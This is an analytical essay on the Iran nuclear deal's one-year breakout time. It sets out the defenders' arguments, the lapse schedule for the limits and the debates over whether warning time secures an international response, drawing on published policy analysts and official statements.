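A one-year breakout time leaves a year to respond only if inspectors detect the breakout immediately. Defenders were confident they would. Nephew expected the IAEA to detect and report a breakout at the known sites within days. In his 2015 Brookings article, he wrote that even the agency's sharpest critics would have to concede that 13,000 extra centrifuges would be hard to miss. Expelling the inspectors would reveal the plan just as quickly. According to Blinken, inspectors already had daily access to the enrichment plants under the 2013 interim agreement.

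Suspicions about other places would take longer to resolve. When a reporter asked Moniz how much of the year Iran could use up by refusing an inspection, he said the procedure would have a definite end, "way inside the year", and that Iran would be in breach of the agreement if it still refused access then.

Defenders also argued that a long breakout is dangerous for the state attempting it. Einhorn points out that each added month gives others more chances to detect the effort and intervene. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* extends the argument to the number of bombs. A state with one untested weapon would depend on the warhead and missile both working the first time, and on the missile getting through its enemies' defences. If it wanted several bombs, it would need several times as much material and would be exposed for longer. With only the permitted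 centrifuges, Iran would need roughly another year to produce the material for each further bomb, though it could shorten that by reinstalling the centrifuges in storage.

Einhorn thought deterring Iran would take more than a long breakout time. Iran already had the knowledge to build a bomb eventually, and no agreement could take that away, so the aim had to be to influence any future decision to build one. He wanted the Security Council to declare that it would meet urgently after a serious violation. He also wanted the president to say publicly that he would use force if other means failed, and Congress to authorize it in advance. The one-year breakout time was one part of this plan, and the other parts were largely outside the deal.

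### Compared with what

In Brookings' *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off with the Iran nuclear deal*, Nephew defends the finished deal by comparing breakout times. He grants that reasonable people could disagree about whether a dash for a bomb was a realistic enough risk to build a policy on, but argues that breakout time had become a standard for judging the deal and that the deal did well by it. The deal lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to a year or more, and the plutonium route, previously a near prospect, would take many years.

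The comparison is stronger for uranium than for plutonium. In Nephew's account of the situation without a deal, the reactor at Arak was producing one or two weapons' worth of plutonium a year. But the reactor was not yet finished, and in 2014 Einhorn estimated that Iran would need two to three years to get a bomb's worth of plutonium from it, even if work resumed at once.

Other defenders argued that a baseline of two or three months was too long, because Iran would expand its programme if the talks failed. Blinken warned that Iran could go back to enriching to 20%, let its stockpile grow, resume work at Arak and shut inspectors out. If other countries blamed Washington for the failure, they might also stop enforcing sanctions. A year earlier, Einhorn had considered the main alternatives to a deal. He expected Iran's leaders to resist any deal that looked like a surrender, however severe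 the sanctions. He thought air strikes would delay the programme only temporarily, and might lead Iran to expel the inspectors and build a bomb as soon as it could.

Critics rejected the idea that the only alternative to this deal was no deal. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, argued that more pressure would produce better terms. Much of the argument over the deal depended on that claim, which nobody could test in 2015. If no better deal was available, the defenders' comparison between this deal and none is very hard to rebut for the first ten years.

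### The schedule on which the limits lapsed

The harder objection concerned what happened after those ten years. Obama raised it himself in Iran Watch's *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework* (2015), five days after the framework was announced. He said the "more relevant fear" was that in years 13, 14 and 15 Iran would have advanced centrifuges and its breakout time would "have shrunk almost down to zero". A moment later he said that the United States was buying a breakout time of at least a year for 13, 14 or 15 years, which contradicts his first statement for any years that both cover. Moniz's written promise, which JTA's *Moniz Iran deal affords one year buffer to prevent nuclear breakout* (2015) quotes, covered only "at least the next ten years".

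The deal's length was a compromise. Einhorn reports that the United States had wanted about 20 years and Iran fewer than five. He suggested giving each provision its own duration, and the negotiators did so.

The public text left out how fast Iran could expand between years 11 and 13. Those details were in an enrichment plan that Iran submitted to the IAEA and that all six powers had approved. In July 2016 a diplomat gave a copy to the Associated Press, whose story appears in CBS News' *AP: Confidential document eases Iran nuke constraints*. Two weeks later, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) reproduced the plan section by section. Together with the public text, it gives the following schedule:

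| Years | Centrifuges | Uranium stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 5,060 IR-1s in use; small tests of advanced models | 300 kg, up to 3.67% |
| 9–10 | Iran may also make up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, without rotors, and test up to 30 of each | Same |
| 11–13 | 2,500–3,500 IR-2ms or IR-4s gradually replace the IR-1s; tests of one full cascade each of IR-6s and IR-8s | Same |
| 14–15 | No apparent limit on IR-2ms and IR-4s; still only 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year | Same |
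| From 16 | No limit | No limit |

A centrifuge cannot enrich uranium without a rotor, the part that spins. The Institute estimates that Iran's more advanced models, the IR-6 and IR-8, would do about 6.5 and 13 times as much enrichment work as an IR-1 in a working cascade.

Sources put different dates on these stages. Nephew dated the end of the first ten years to 2025 and the end of the first fifteen to 2030. The Associated Press and Davenport's *Iran Requests IAEA Review Security* (2016) both put the first replacement of IR-1s in January 2027. Counting years from the start of the agreement is therefore safer than relying on calendar dates.

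Ross (2016), in *Preserving the JCPOA Means Sending Iran the Right Deterrent Signals*, stresses that after fifteen years the deal would no longer bar Iran from making highly enriched or even weapons-grade uranium. Iran would still be forbidden to build a weapon, but it could legally produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one, which is the step that breakout time measures.

### How fast the year would shrink

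The administration never published an estimate for the later years. After the leak, a State Department spokesman said that breakout time "does not go off a cliff". He said it would fall gradually after year 10, largely because the stockpile limit would last until year 15, and would not be halved by year 11. Moniz told the Associated Press that the administration had always made clear it was promising a one-year breakout time for ten years, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Iran deal add-on will relax nuclear restrictions after Year 10, report says*. Moniz also confirmed that Iran could install any number of advanced centrifuges after year 13, according to Jahn (2016), in *Document Shows Less Limits on Iran Nuke Work*.

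Outsiders did publish figures, and they range widely:

| Source | Period | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Science and International Security, 2015 | Year 13 | 6 months |
| Institute for Science and International Security, 2016 | End of year 13 | 4 months |
| Bipartisan Policy Center | Year 13 | About 10 weeks |
| Bipartisan Policy Center | From year 16 | Under 3 weeks |
| Ross | By 2030 | Essentially zero |

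The Institute based its first estimate on conversations with American and European officials, and its second on the leaked plan. Under the plan, Iran's capacity would grow steadily from about 5,000 SWU a year to about 12,500, and the two test cascades would bring it to nearly 14,600. That is about three times the capacity Iran had when its breakout time was twelve months, so the Institute divided twelve months by three. It acknowledged that this scaling might underestimate breakout time. For example, a plant three times as large still needs time to switch over to making bomb material.

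This estimate is compatible with the State Department's denial. If capacity grows steadily over three years, the same scaling gives a breakout time of about eight months at the end of year 11, six at the end of year 12 and four at the end of year 13. The spokesman was right that breakout time would not be halved by year 11, but on this estimate it would be halved by the end of year 12. The leak contradicts the Arms Control Association's claim that Iran's overall capacity would stay the same in years 11 to 13.

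The Bipartisan Policy Center's estimate for year 13 is shorter because the Center had to guess what was in the plan. It assumed that from year 9 Iran would make 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, with each year's output equivalent to 4,400 IR-1s. Five years of production, added to the original machines, gives the equivalent of about 27,000 IR-1s and a breakout time of just under ten weeks. But the plan allowed Iran to run only about 150 IR-6s and 84 IR-8s by then, with the rest in storage. The ten-week estimate therefore assumes that all of Iran's advanced machines are already running, and four months is closer to what the plan allowed. The time an actual dash would take depends on how quickly Iran could bring machines out of storage, which was also an issue in the dispute over the first ten years.

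From year 16 onward the estimates differ much less. The Center assumed that Iran would have the equivalent of at least 35,000 IR-1s and enough low-enriched uranium for a bomb. By its figures, breakout would then take a little over three weeks, or just under three if the old IR-1s were still running. The Institute reports that soon after year 13 Iran wanted to reach a larger capacity of 100,000 SWU a year, about what the Bushehr power station needs for its fuel. With that capacity, Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in about two weeks, even if it still kept to the 300 kg limit. Ross was right in substance, though "zero" is a slight exaggeration.

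These are estimates of what Iran would be allowed to do, and it might not manage all of it. The IR-4 had worked badly, and its carbon-fibre bellows, a flexible joint in the rotor, tended to crack. The IR-8 had not yet enriched any uranium. The Institute also thought Iran might delay or drop the expansion, since it had almost no hope of making enriched uranium as cheaply as it could buy it.

### Waiting out the limits

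Some critics feared what would happen if Iran kept the deal. In *One Year to Implementation of the JCPOA*, a chapter from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Landau, Asculai and Stein describe the scenario that worried them most. Iran complies for ten or fifteen years, benefits from sanctions relief and keeps working on better centrifuges. When the limits end, it has a large, advanced programme that the major powers have accepted as legitimate, and the world's attention has moved elsewhere.

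In the early years of the deal, a government that had given up on nuclear weapons would behave in much the same way as one that was waiting for the limits to expire. This undercuts the administration's argument, made by Blinken, that the deal should last long enough for Iran to build a record of compliance, after which others could treat it like any other member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For the same reason, Landau and colleagues were not surprised that Iran had mostly complied in the first year. They looked instead at Iran's missile tests, its attempts to buy forbidden goods and its conduct in the region, and saw no sign of moderation.

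That evidence is not conclusive either, since a state can arm its allies and test missiles without wanting a bomb. But the critics were right that ten years of compliance would be rather weak evidence of how a state would behave in the eleventh.

### The replies

Defenders answered first that inspection would outlast the limits. Iran would accept the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to undeclared as well as declared places, and officials expected that commitment to be permanent. Inspectors would also monitor the early stages of the uranium supply chain, starting with the mines, for 25 years. Moniz called the result "a forever agreement, in a certain sense, with different stages".

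Permanent inspection would help uncover secret plants, but it would do less against an open dash, because earlier detection does not slow the dash. The Bipartisan Policy Center noted that governments had lived with a breakout time of two to three months under the interim agreement, and that the deal's dispute procedure would take 30 days. It concluded that the powers would struggle to stop a breakout of about four weeks or less, and that Iran would then have a nuclear weapons capability in practice. By this test, inspection could still give useful warning in year 13, but hardly any from year 16. The threshold is rough, since a president sure of the evidence would not have to wait for the dispute procedure to finish.

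The second reply was that a decade of limits was worth having even if nothing followed it. Obama told NPR that if Iran had not changed by the end of the period, a future president would know much more about its programme and have the same options he had in 2015. He insisted that the deal did not depend on Iran becoming more moderate. Nephew added that some of the delay would continue after the limits expired. Iran had been building the Arak reactor since 2007, and he thought it could not have another of that kind before 2035.

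It is less clear that a president in year 16 would have the same options. That president could still order an attack, with better intelligence. But Iran's large enrichment industry would be legal by then, which would make it harder to justify acting before a dash had begun, and a dash might take only weeks. Ross, who had advised Obama on the Middle East, accepted that the deal had reduced the immediate threat. He wanted the next administration to say plainly that it would respond to a move toward a weapon with force, not sanctions, because slower responses were unlikely to work in the later years.

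The projections give the defenders some support. The Institute projects a breakout time of four months at the end of year 13, longer than the two to three months of early 2015, and the Bipartisan Policy Center projects ten weeks, about the same as in early 2015. Even by the critics' numbers, Iran would be no closer to a bomb's worth of material after thirteen years of the deal than it was at the start. It would get much closer after that, but few people expected its breakout time to stay at two months until 2028 without a deal.

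### A fixed delay and better machines

The amount of enrichment work needed for a bomb stays constant, but better centrifuges do it faster, so a fixed limit on the number of machines secures less breakout time as they improve. If Iran had switched entirely to IR-8s, holding it to the capacity of 5,060 IR-1s would have meant a limit of fewer than 400 machines, which no Iranian government was likely to accept for long.

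In 2014 Einhorn had suggested avoiding this problem by limiting total capacity in SWU and letting Iran choose the machines. An allowance of 3,600 SWU, for example, would permit 4,000 IR-1s or 900 IR-2ms. The leaked plan used a version of this idea for years 11 to 13, but only if an IR-4 produced between 3.6 and 5 SWU a year. Within that range, the permitted number of machines fell as the output per machine rose, which kept the total near 12,500 SWU. Above 5 SWU, the number stayed at 2,500, so an improved IR-4 that produced 6 SWU would have brought the total to 15,000. The Institute for Science and International Security therefore thought the plan gave Iran a reason to make its centrifuges spin faster.

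The stockpile limit depends less on technology, since 300 kg of low-enriched uranium is the same whatever centrifuges a state owns. But the time it adds to a breakout also shrinks as enrichment capacity grows. By Henderson's figures, holding Iran to 300 kg instead of an ample stockpile adds about 2,200 SWU of work. That work takes five months with the centrifuges allowed in year 1, less than two months with those allowed by the end of year 13, and about eight days with the capacity of 100,000 SWU per year that Iran hoped to build.

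Restricting research can slow all this down, and the deal did so for eight to ten years, but it could not undo what Iran's engineers learned. This became an issue in 2022, when negotiators tried to restore the deal, which the United States had left in 2018. The online magazine *Responsible Statecraft*, which favoured restoring it, described the opponents' case in *Don't listen to Iran deal opponents' phony complaints about 'breakout'*. They argued that Iran could ship out its uranium and take down its centrifuges, but its scientists would keep their experience, so a restored deal might secure a breakout time of only about six months, compared with twelve under the original. The magazine did not dispute this, but replied that without a deal Iran's breakout time was already about a month and would soon be zero.

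Both sides could be right. A breakout time of six months is much better than one month, and the other six months of the one-year margin were permanently lost. This kind of delay is most useful when it begins early, before the restricted country has learned how to build better machines, and it has to be renegotiated on worse terms each time it runs out.

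## The argument that a year of warning does not secure a response

A year of warning is useful only if other governments act on it, and some critics of the deal doubted that they would. This doubt is much older than the Iran talks. In 1960, diplomats were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and most of the debate was about how to detect a secret explosion. Fred Iklé (1960), who later ran the US government's arms control agency, argued in the RAND memorandum *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it also expects the consequences to outweigh what it gains by cheating.

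Fred Iklé developed the argument in "After Detection—What?", published in Foreign Affairs in January 1961. In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Roberts (2001) summarises the article and asks how well it had aged. Iklé argued that detection will not deter a state that thinks it can prevent, evade or tolerate the reaction. A government designing an agreement therefore has to study how a violator might escape punishment as well as how it might avoid detection.

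### Iklé's four reactions

Iklé expected little from world opinion. He thought people forget quickly, and he doubted their indignation would soon lead to political or military changes that hurt the violator.

The injured country could also impose political and economic sanctions itself. Iklé thought these would affect a cautious government more than an adventurous one. He expected the injured country to find them hard to keep up, because it might not want to endanger its other long-term policies over a violation that had already succeeded. He also doubted that sanctions would work without military measures behind them.

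One kind of military measure would restore the balance that existed before the agreement. Under a test ban, the injured country would presumably start testing again. Iklé thought this a weak deterrent, because a violator that is caught ends up no worse off than if it had never signed, and one that escapes notice comes out ahead.

The injured country could also go beyond restoring the balance, treating the violation as proof of hostile intentions and building up its forces until the violator was worse off than before. Iklé thought this prospect would deter better, but only if the country showed in advance that it was ready for the "double sacrifice" of a heavier defence budget and a more dangerous arms race. He doubted that democracies in the Cold War would manage this.

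By this standard, the main penalty in the Iran deal was weak. If Iran cheated, the old sanctions would return, which would restore the earlier situation except that Iran would keep whatever it had earned in the meantime. Any heavier penalty, such as an attack, would have to come from outside the deal.

The prospect of detection did not deter the Soviet Union from building an illegal radar. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, report that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences, including where they could put early-warning radars. Americans thought an illegal radar very unlikely because the other side would almost certainly see it, but the Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk. Koch and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders expected an American reaction they could tolerate.

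### Warning in time to do something

Albert Wohlstetter, an influential American nuclear strategist, argued in a 1976 article (reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics*, Zarate and Sokolski 2009) that inspectors have to detect a state's approach to a bomb early enough for other governments to respond, and that discovering a broken agreement is not enough. By this reasoning, no inspection system could effectively safeguard material that was only weeks, days or hours away from use in a bomb.

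Wohlstetter worried most that a state could get this close legally. It could stockpile separated plutonium as reactor fuel, under full inspection, and break no rule until it began making weapons. Such a state might be closer to exploding a bomb than the United States was in the spring of 1947, when American bombs lay in pieces in crates and the country had no skilled teams to assemble them.

A year is also less warning than the first planners of nuclear control hoped for. Wohlstetter recalls that the American proposals of 1946 relied on "denaturing" plutonium, or contaminating it with isotopes that were supposed to make it useless in a bomb. The planners expected this, together with international ownership of the dangerous plants, to provide two to three years of warning. They were wrong, because denatured plutonium can still explode with great force.

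*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), by Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, examines whether the IAEA's detection goals give enough warning. Cochran accepts the agency's conversion time of seven to ten days for bomb-ready metal. He estimates that Los Alamos took nine days or less to make the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb. He therefore considers the one-month detection goal too long.

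Faster inspection would not help much. Cochran thought even a month was far too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state from making a weapon. There would not be enough time for the IAEA's staff to write a report for its governing board and for the board to refer the matter to the Security Council.

Cochran thought that meeting the agency's one-year goal for low-enriched uranium would probably not give timely warning either. He also thought the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller, which would leave even less time.

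He concluded that states without nuclear weapons should not have enrichment plants at all. Wohlstetter similarly wanted suppliers to deny such states the material rather than rely on monitoring it. Israel took much the same position during the Iran talks. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Kerry*, its strategic affairs minister, Yuval Steinitz, told the British foreign secretary in April 2014 that Iran would remain a threshold state as long as it kept its enrichment plants.

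Cochran's criticism of the one-year detection goal does not apply directly to a one-year breakout time. If inspectors noticed a dash within days, as the deal's defenders expected, governments would have nearly all of the year to respond.

### From a suspicion to a sanction

Michael Hayden (a former CIA director), Olli Heinonen (the former IAEA official) and Ray Takeyh (an American specialist on Iran) argued in The Washington Post in 2015 that a year of warning might not be enough. Their article, which the Bahraini think-tank Derasat reposted as *The Iran Time Bomb*, describes how a suspected violation would move through the bureaucracy.

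American intelligence would first have to be sure of its information. Several agencies, along with the Energy Department and the national laboratories, would want to examine the data, and the director of national intelligence could take months to become confident enough to bring a case to the president.

The United States would then pass its evidence to the IAEA, holding back whatever might expose its sources. The agency would ask Iran for access to the suspect sites. Iran would probably dispute the evidence, bargain over the terms, and eventually show inspectors some things but keep key data and people from them. This could also take months. If the IAEA had found the violation first, the United States would still want to check it for itself.

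Next, the United States would have to persuade the other powers, including Russia and China, which can veto action in the Security Council. Hayden, Heinonen and Takeyh say this would take "at least a few more months." Only then could governments impose new sanctions, which would take time to hurt an economy that the deal had reopened to trade and investment.

Roberts gives reasons to think these estimates are not inflated. American evidence had often failed to convince other governments. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and many friendly governments came to distrust the administration. In 1998 the Clinton administration bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan and could not persuade its critics that the plant was involved in making weapons. Roberts adds that some governments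 must find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to act on it.

The Security Council's record was no better. It supported the weapons inspectors in Iraq for several years, until some members became eager to buy Iraqi oil again. By early 1998 Iraq had divided the Council enough to rule out military action. Governments also care most about violations near them. Roberts found that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states little interest in Iraq's. "A few more months" may even be optimistic, since it assumes that the Council would eventually agree.

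But the slowest parts of this procedure apply to a disputed violation. Intelligence agencies need months to interpret hints about an unfamiliar building, and the IAEA has to negotiate access to places where it has no inspectors. The one-year estimate covers only an open dash at Natanz, which would leave little to confirm. The critics are therefore comparing the time needed to respond to a hidden or disputed violation with the time available in an open dash.

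### Cheating in small steps

Their better argument is that no single discovery of cheating would seem worth a crisis. They expected Iran to cheat only in small steps, perhaps by enriching slightly above the limit, building an undeclared installation or experimenting with weapon design.

Small violations can shorten breakout time before a dash for a bomb begins, for example if Iran kept uranium that it was supposed to dilute or ship out. To stop this, other governments would have had to threaten serious consequences over a few hundred kilograms of reactor-grade uranium.

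Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of intelligence failures and Albert's wife, had described the same process in India in a 1970s study that Zarate and Sokolski also reprint. She follows the "critical time" India would have needed to make a nuclear explosive. Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic energy programme, said before his death in early 1966 that India could do it in 18 months. By that spring, some Indians were saying six months. She points out that a government can keep shortening this time without announcing that it wants a bomb, and even while it sincerely intends not to build one.

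In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using Canadian and American assistance meant for peaceful purposes. It called the explosion peaceful and so denied breaking any agreement. The first signs of the programme had appeared at least eight years earlier, and Roberta Wohlstetter considers the episode less a failure of intelligence than a failure to decide on a response.

### Giving up sanctions to gain time

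Senator Menendez raised a different objection with Kerry at the April 2014 hearing. According to the transcript in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *National Security and Foreign Policy Priorities in the Fiscal Year 2015* (2014), he thought the United States would give up its sanctions in return for lead time, and would then have no sanctions to use during that time. Since new sanctions would take at least six months to become enforceable, a future president would have to choose between accepting a nuclear-armed Iran and going to war.

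Kerry had answered that sanctions would not make the difference once Iran had decided to dash. Menendez did not really dispute this, but he replied that sanctions matter earlier, because fear of economic damage, and of the unrest it might cause, had brought Iran to the talks and would influence whether it ever decided to dash. His argument is close to Iklé's. In his view, the deal would give more warning of a violation while making the consequences less frightening.

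This objection is serious, but it leaves out part of the effect of lifting sanctions. A country that has regained its trade has something to lose, so the threat of restoring sanctions might deter it more than continuing them would. But foreign companies would lose that trade too, so their governments might be slow to restore sanctions. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger. Menendez also needed another way to get Iran to accept limits, since Iran was negotiating to have the sanctions lifted.

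### The test as an inequality

These arguments can be put as a simple test. A response can prevent a state from getting its material only if

time to notice + time to confirm + time to decide + time to act + time to take effect < breakout time

The left side is the response time. Adding up the time for each step assumes that each has to wait for the one before. If governments can do some of them at once, for example by drafting sanctions while the IAEA is still asking for access, the response takes less time than the sum.

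The following table works through two cases. All the figures are illustrative.

| Step | Sanctions through the Security Council | Force by a single state |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 1 week | 1 week |
| Confirming | 16 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Deciding | 12 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Acting | 26 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Taking effect | 26 weeks | 1 week |
| Response time | 81 weeks | 8 weeks |

In the sanctions case, the 16 weeks consist of about two months for American intelligence and two for the talks over access. The 12 weeks are one reading of "a few more months", and the 26 weeks for acting are the minimum Menendez gave. The other figures, including all those for force, are guesses.

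With a breakout time of 52 weeks, sanctions come 29 weeks too late, while force comes with 44 weeks to spare. Force would also have come in time, though only just, with the two to three months of breakout time Iran had before the deal.

Under more favorable assumptions, sanctions could take effect within a year. Confirming an open dash at a known plant might take two weeks, which cuts the total to 67 weeks, still too long. If governments also restore old sanctions rather than negotiate new ones, the deal's 30-day dispute procedure might take about four weeks and putting the sanctions back into force another four, which reduces the total to 37 weeks. That is well within a year but not within six months, because the sanctions alone need six months to take effect.

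So there is a plausible case in which a year is enough and six months is not, but it is fragile. If Iran had already cut its breakout time by 16 weeks through small violations, it would have 36 weeks left, and the restored sanctions would come a week too late.

The last figure is the most doubtful. Sanctions have worked only once the government abandons its dash for a bomb, which may be long after its economy begins to suffer. If its leaders have decided that a bomb is worth any economic cost, no breakout time is long enough for sanctions to stop them. If they are still undecided, the prospect of sanctions might stop them within days.

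There is some evidence for both possibilities. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, thought sanctions were important in getting its leaders to make the decisions Washington wanted. Koch and colleagues, who studied North Korea and three other cases, thought the threat of military action might be the most effective inducement in three of the four.

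### Acting alone and deciding in advance

Hayden, Heinonen and Takeyh concede the simplest reply to their argument, which is that the United States could attack Iran without asking the Security Council. But they answer that the United States had never used force in response to a violation of an arms-control agreement since the invention of nuclear weapons.

That was true in 2015, but only on a narrow reading. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 for obstructing the inspectors, and invaded it in 2003. The critics can reasonably leave Iraq out because its obligations were imposed after a defeat, but an Iranian leader trying to predict American behaviour would hardly have ignored it. In 2025, years after the United States left the deal, American aircraft bombed Iran's enrichment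 plants.

Iraq also shows how damaging force can be. Koch and colleagues judge that the 1998 bombing was counterproductive and that the invasion settled the question of compliance but did enormous harm. Two years before the invasion, Roberts saw a case for American military action where the Security Council had failed, because it might reassure allies and show other states that the rules mattered. But he also expected it to anger Russia, China and many of America's friends, which would make it harder to organise a coalition against the next violator.

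Nephew offers another reply, that the United States believed it could stop a dash even when Iran's breakout time was only a few months. Kerry's testimony is consistent with this, although he spoke of responding and did not promise that the response would succeed. If they were right, the critics were wrong to suggest that Iran could get its material before anyone could stop it. But then the months the deal added were useful mainly for diplomacy and sanctions, which the critics thought would take too long.

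Governments could also agree on their responses before a violation occurs. Koch and colleagues recommend that the United States identify the most likely violations and decide, as far as possible, how it would respond to each. They admit that a government may not want to be seen preparing for its partner to cheat, but they think the preparation would send an essential message to a potential violator. Einhorn's proposal that Congress authorize force in advance was one such plan.

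Advance agreement mainly shortens the time for deciding and acting. In the sanctions example, it cuts the two from a combined 38 weeks to eight. It does not make sanctions take effect faster or guarantee that a government will keep its word. A president authorized to use force can still decline to use it. Kerry left himself room even in a hearing where he wanted to sound firm. The Jerusalem Post's headline reported him as saying that the United States "would" respond immediately, but in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's transcript he calls this only "the greater likelihood".

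### Time and the will to act

If a lack of time were the main obstacle, governments that had plenty of it should usually have succeeded. The four cases that Koch and colleagues studied suggest otherwise:

| Violator and obligation | Period studied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles | 1919–1935 | Unresolved; contributed to the Second World War |
| Soviet Union, the Krasnoyarsk radar | 1983–1993 | Resolved peacefully |
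| Iraq, disarmament ordered by the Security Council | 1991–2003 | Resolved by invasion |
| North Korea, several nuclear agreements | 1992–2009 | Unresolved |

In each case the other side had years to respond. Koch and colleagues conclude that differences in stakes and resolve may matter more than anything else. In Germany, Iraq and North Korea, the violator generally cared much more about cheating than the others cared about stopping it. The United States cared as much about the radar as the Soviet Union did, and kept demanding its removal for more than six years. Even then, the Soviet Union might have held out longer if Mikhail Gorbachev had not come to power.

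India's explosion fits this pattern, because another year of warning would not have removed the reasons American officials were reluctant to punish India. According to Roberta Wohlstetter, their agreements with India were ambiguous, American companies stood to lose business, and nobody wanted to take the blame for a famine in a poor country.

More time can even weaken the response, because a coalition that is angry at the start of a crisis may lose interest within a year. By 1927 Britain and France were tired of enforcing the Treaty of Versailles, and a few years after the Gulf War several members of the Security Council wanted normal relations with Iraq. Iklé's remark about the short memory of world opinion also applies to governments.

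Koch and colleagues chose cases in which a state had cheated, and they acknowledge that this may skew their findings. A state that considers cheating and decides against it usually leaves no record. None of the four cases was an open dash, in which everyone knows roughly when it will be too late. Such a deadline might push governments to act when a slow accumulation of violations would not. Time may therefore still be useful, even though the cases show that it is not enough to produce a response.

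How long a response takes also depends on how willing a government is to act. A government ready to bomb at the first clear evidence may need only weeks, so two or three months of breakout time would be enough. If a government will never accept the consequences of acting, it would not respond even with five years of warning. The extra months matter to a government between these extremes, which would eventually use force but first wants to try sanctions and show its allies that it has tried. Einhorn's account suggests that the United States was such a government when it negotiated the deal. The value of the year to the United States depended mostly on whether pressure short of war could change the minds of Iran's leaders within a few months of their deciding to build a bomb.

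## The argument that breakout time measures the wrong danger

Even a government that responds at once gains little from a year of warning if the state it is watching gets its bomb some other way. Several critics thought breakout time described a path that Iran would probably never take. Some of these critics hoped to save the talks by letting Iran keep more centrifuges, while others thought the one-year target was helping the Obama administration sell a bad deal.

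### Secret sites

In *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, the nuclear policy specialist Acton (2014) argued that a state that wanted a bomb would almost certainly attempt a "sneak-out", making the nuclear material at secret sites, which breakout time does not cover. He pointed to the six countries that the IAEA had found in violation of their nonproliferation commitments: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania and Syria. All six had hidden nuclear work that they should have reported, and none had openly tried to seize material that inspectors were monitoring.

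Iran had tried a sneak-out twice. When an opposition group exposed its programme in August 2002, Iran was running one secret facility in Tehran and building two more, including the plant at Natanz. In 2006 it resumed tunnelling into a mountain near Qom to build Fordow, which it declared only in September 2009, when Western governments were about to reveal it. Einhorn notes that Fordow was too small to be of much use to a civilian power programme but well suited to making weapons-grade uranium in secret.

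Documents that Israeli agents took from a storage site in Iran in 2018 support this reading. *How Close Is Iran to the Bomb?* (Samore, 2022) describes the AMAD Plan, which Iran's leaders approved around 1999. They wanted five weapons by 2004, one to test and four for missiles, and planned to build them in secret with uranium from the tunnels near Qom.

Acton's list of six countries is weaker evidence than it looks, because states that the IAEA catches in violation have usually hidden something, and a list of them will therefore consist mostly of secret programmes. Michael Eisenstadt, in the Washington Institute's *Deterring an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* (2015), also considers sneak-out the greater threat, but he notes that Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea made bomb material at known sites. North Korea comes close to a true breakout. In 2002 and 2003 it expelled the inspectors, announced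 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and went on to extract plutonium from fuel the inspectors had been monitoring. If inspection has deterred other states from racing to make bomb material at known plants, that is a reason to keep those plants under tight control.

American intelligence agencies had taken a similar view to Acton's in a 2007 estimate (reproduced by the Acronym Institute), judging with "moderate confidence" that Iran would probably use covert facilities to make its material. Albright (2014), in *Iranian Nuclear Talks*, told a House subcommittee that this no longer held. In 2007 Iran had few centrifuges and was secretly building Fordow. Fordow's later exposure did Iran great damage, because Russia became much more critical and sanctions became easier to agree. Albright therefore expected Iran to build up its known plants under a civilian label and to choose an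 open route, a secret one or a mixture only if it decided to make a bomb. Sharp limits on those plants would force it to start from a low level whichever route it chose.

This is the best reply to Acton, because it does not require guessing which route Iran would take. Its strength depends on how much a secret plant would need from the known programme.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute thought the official estimate focused on the wrong one of Iran's known plants. Natanz was exposed to air strikes, so other countries could stop a dash for a bomb there. Fordow was deep enough to survive an Israeli attack and perhaps an American one, so breakout time would matter much less once centrifuges were running there. Other countries would have to act while Iran was still moving centrifuges back into Fordow, and they might not consider that grounds for war. The final deal reduced this danger by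 leaving only 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges at Fordow. These would take about five years to make enough material for a bomb from natural uranium, so Iran would first have to bring in thousands more, or about a thousand IR-2ms, while inspectors watched.

### From material to a weapon

In the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), Kelsey Davenport and Julia Masterson describe weaponization, the work that remains once a state has the material for a bomb. Engineers have to turn the enriched gas into powder and the powder into a metal core. Then they have to assemble the core with the bomb's other parts and fit the bomb to a missile or another delivery system.

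Estimates of how long this would take Iran range from a few months to two years. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) reported that analysts generally assumed no more than six months. Ali Vaez, in Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015), gave 6 to 18 months. Samore cites an Israeli intelligence officer who said in 2020 that it could take two years, though Iran might have a device to test in less than one. Much of the spread comes from what each analyst counts as a weapon. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* gives months for a crude device and a year or more for a missile warhead.

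In Slate's *The Trouble With "Breakout Capacity"* (2014), Greg Thielmann and Robert Wright proposed counting the full time Iran would need to build a deliverable weapon, which they called the "effective breakout time." They put it at around a year or longer, when Iran's ordinary breakout time was about two months. By the same reasoning, the final deal would have kept Iran up to two years from a usable weapon.

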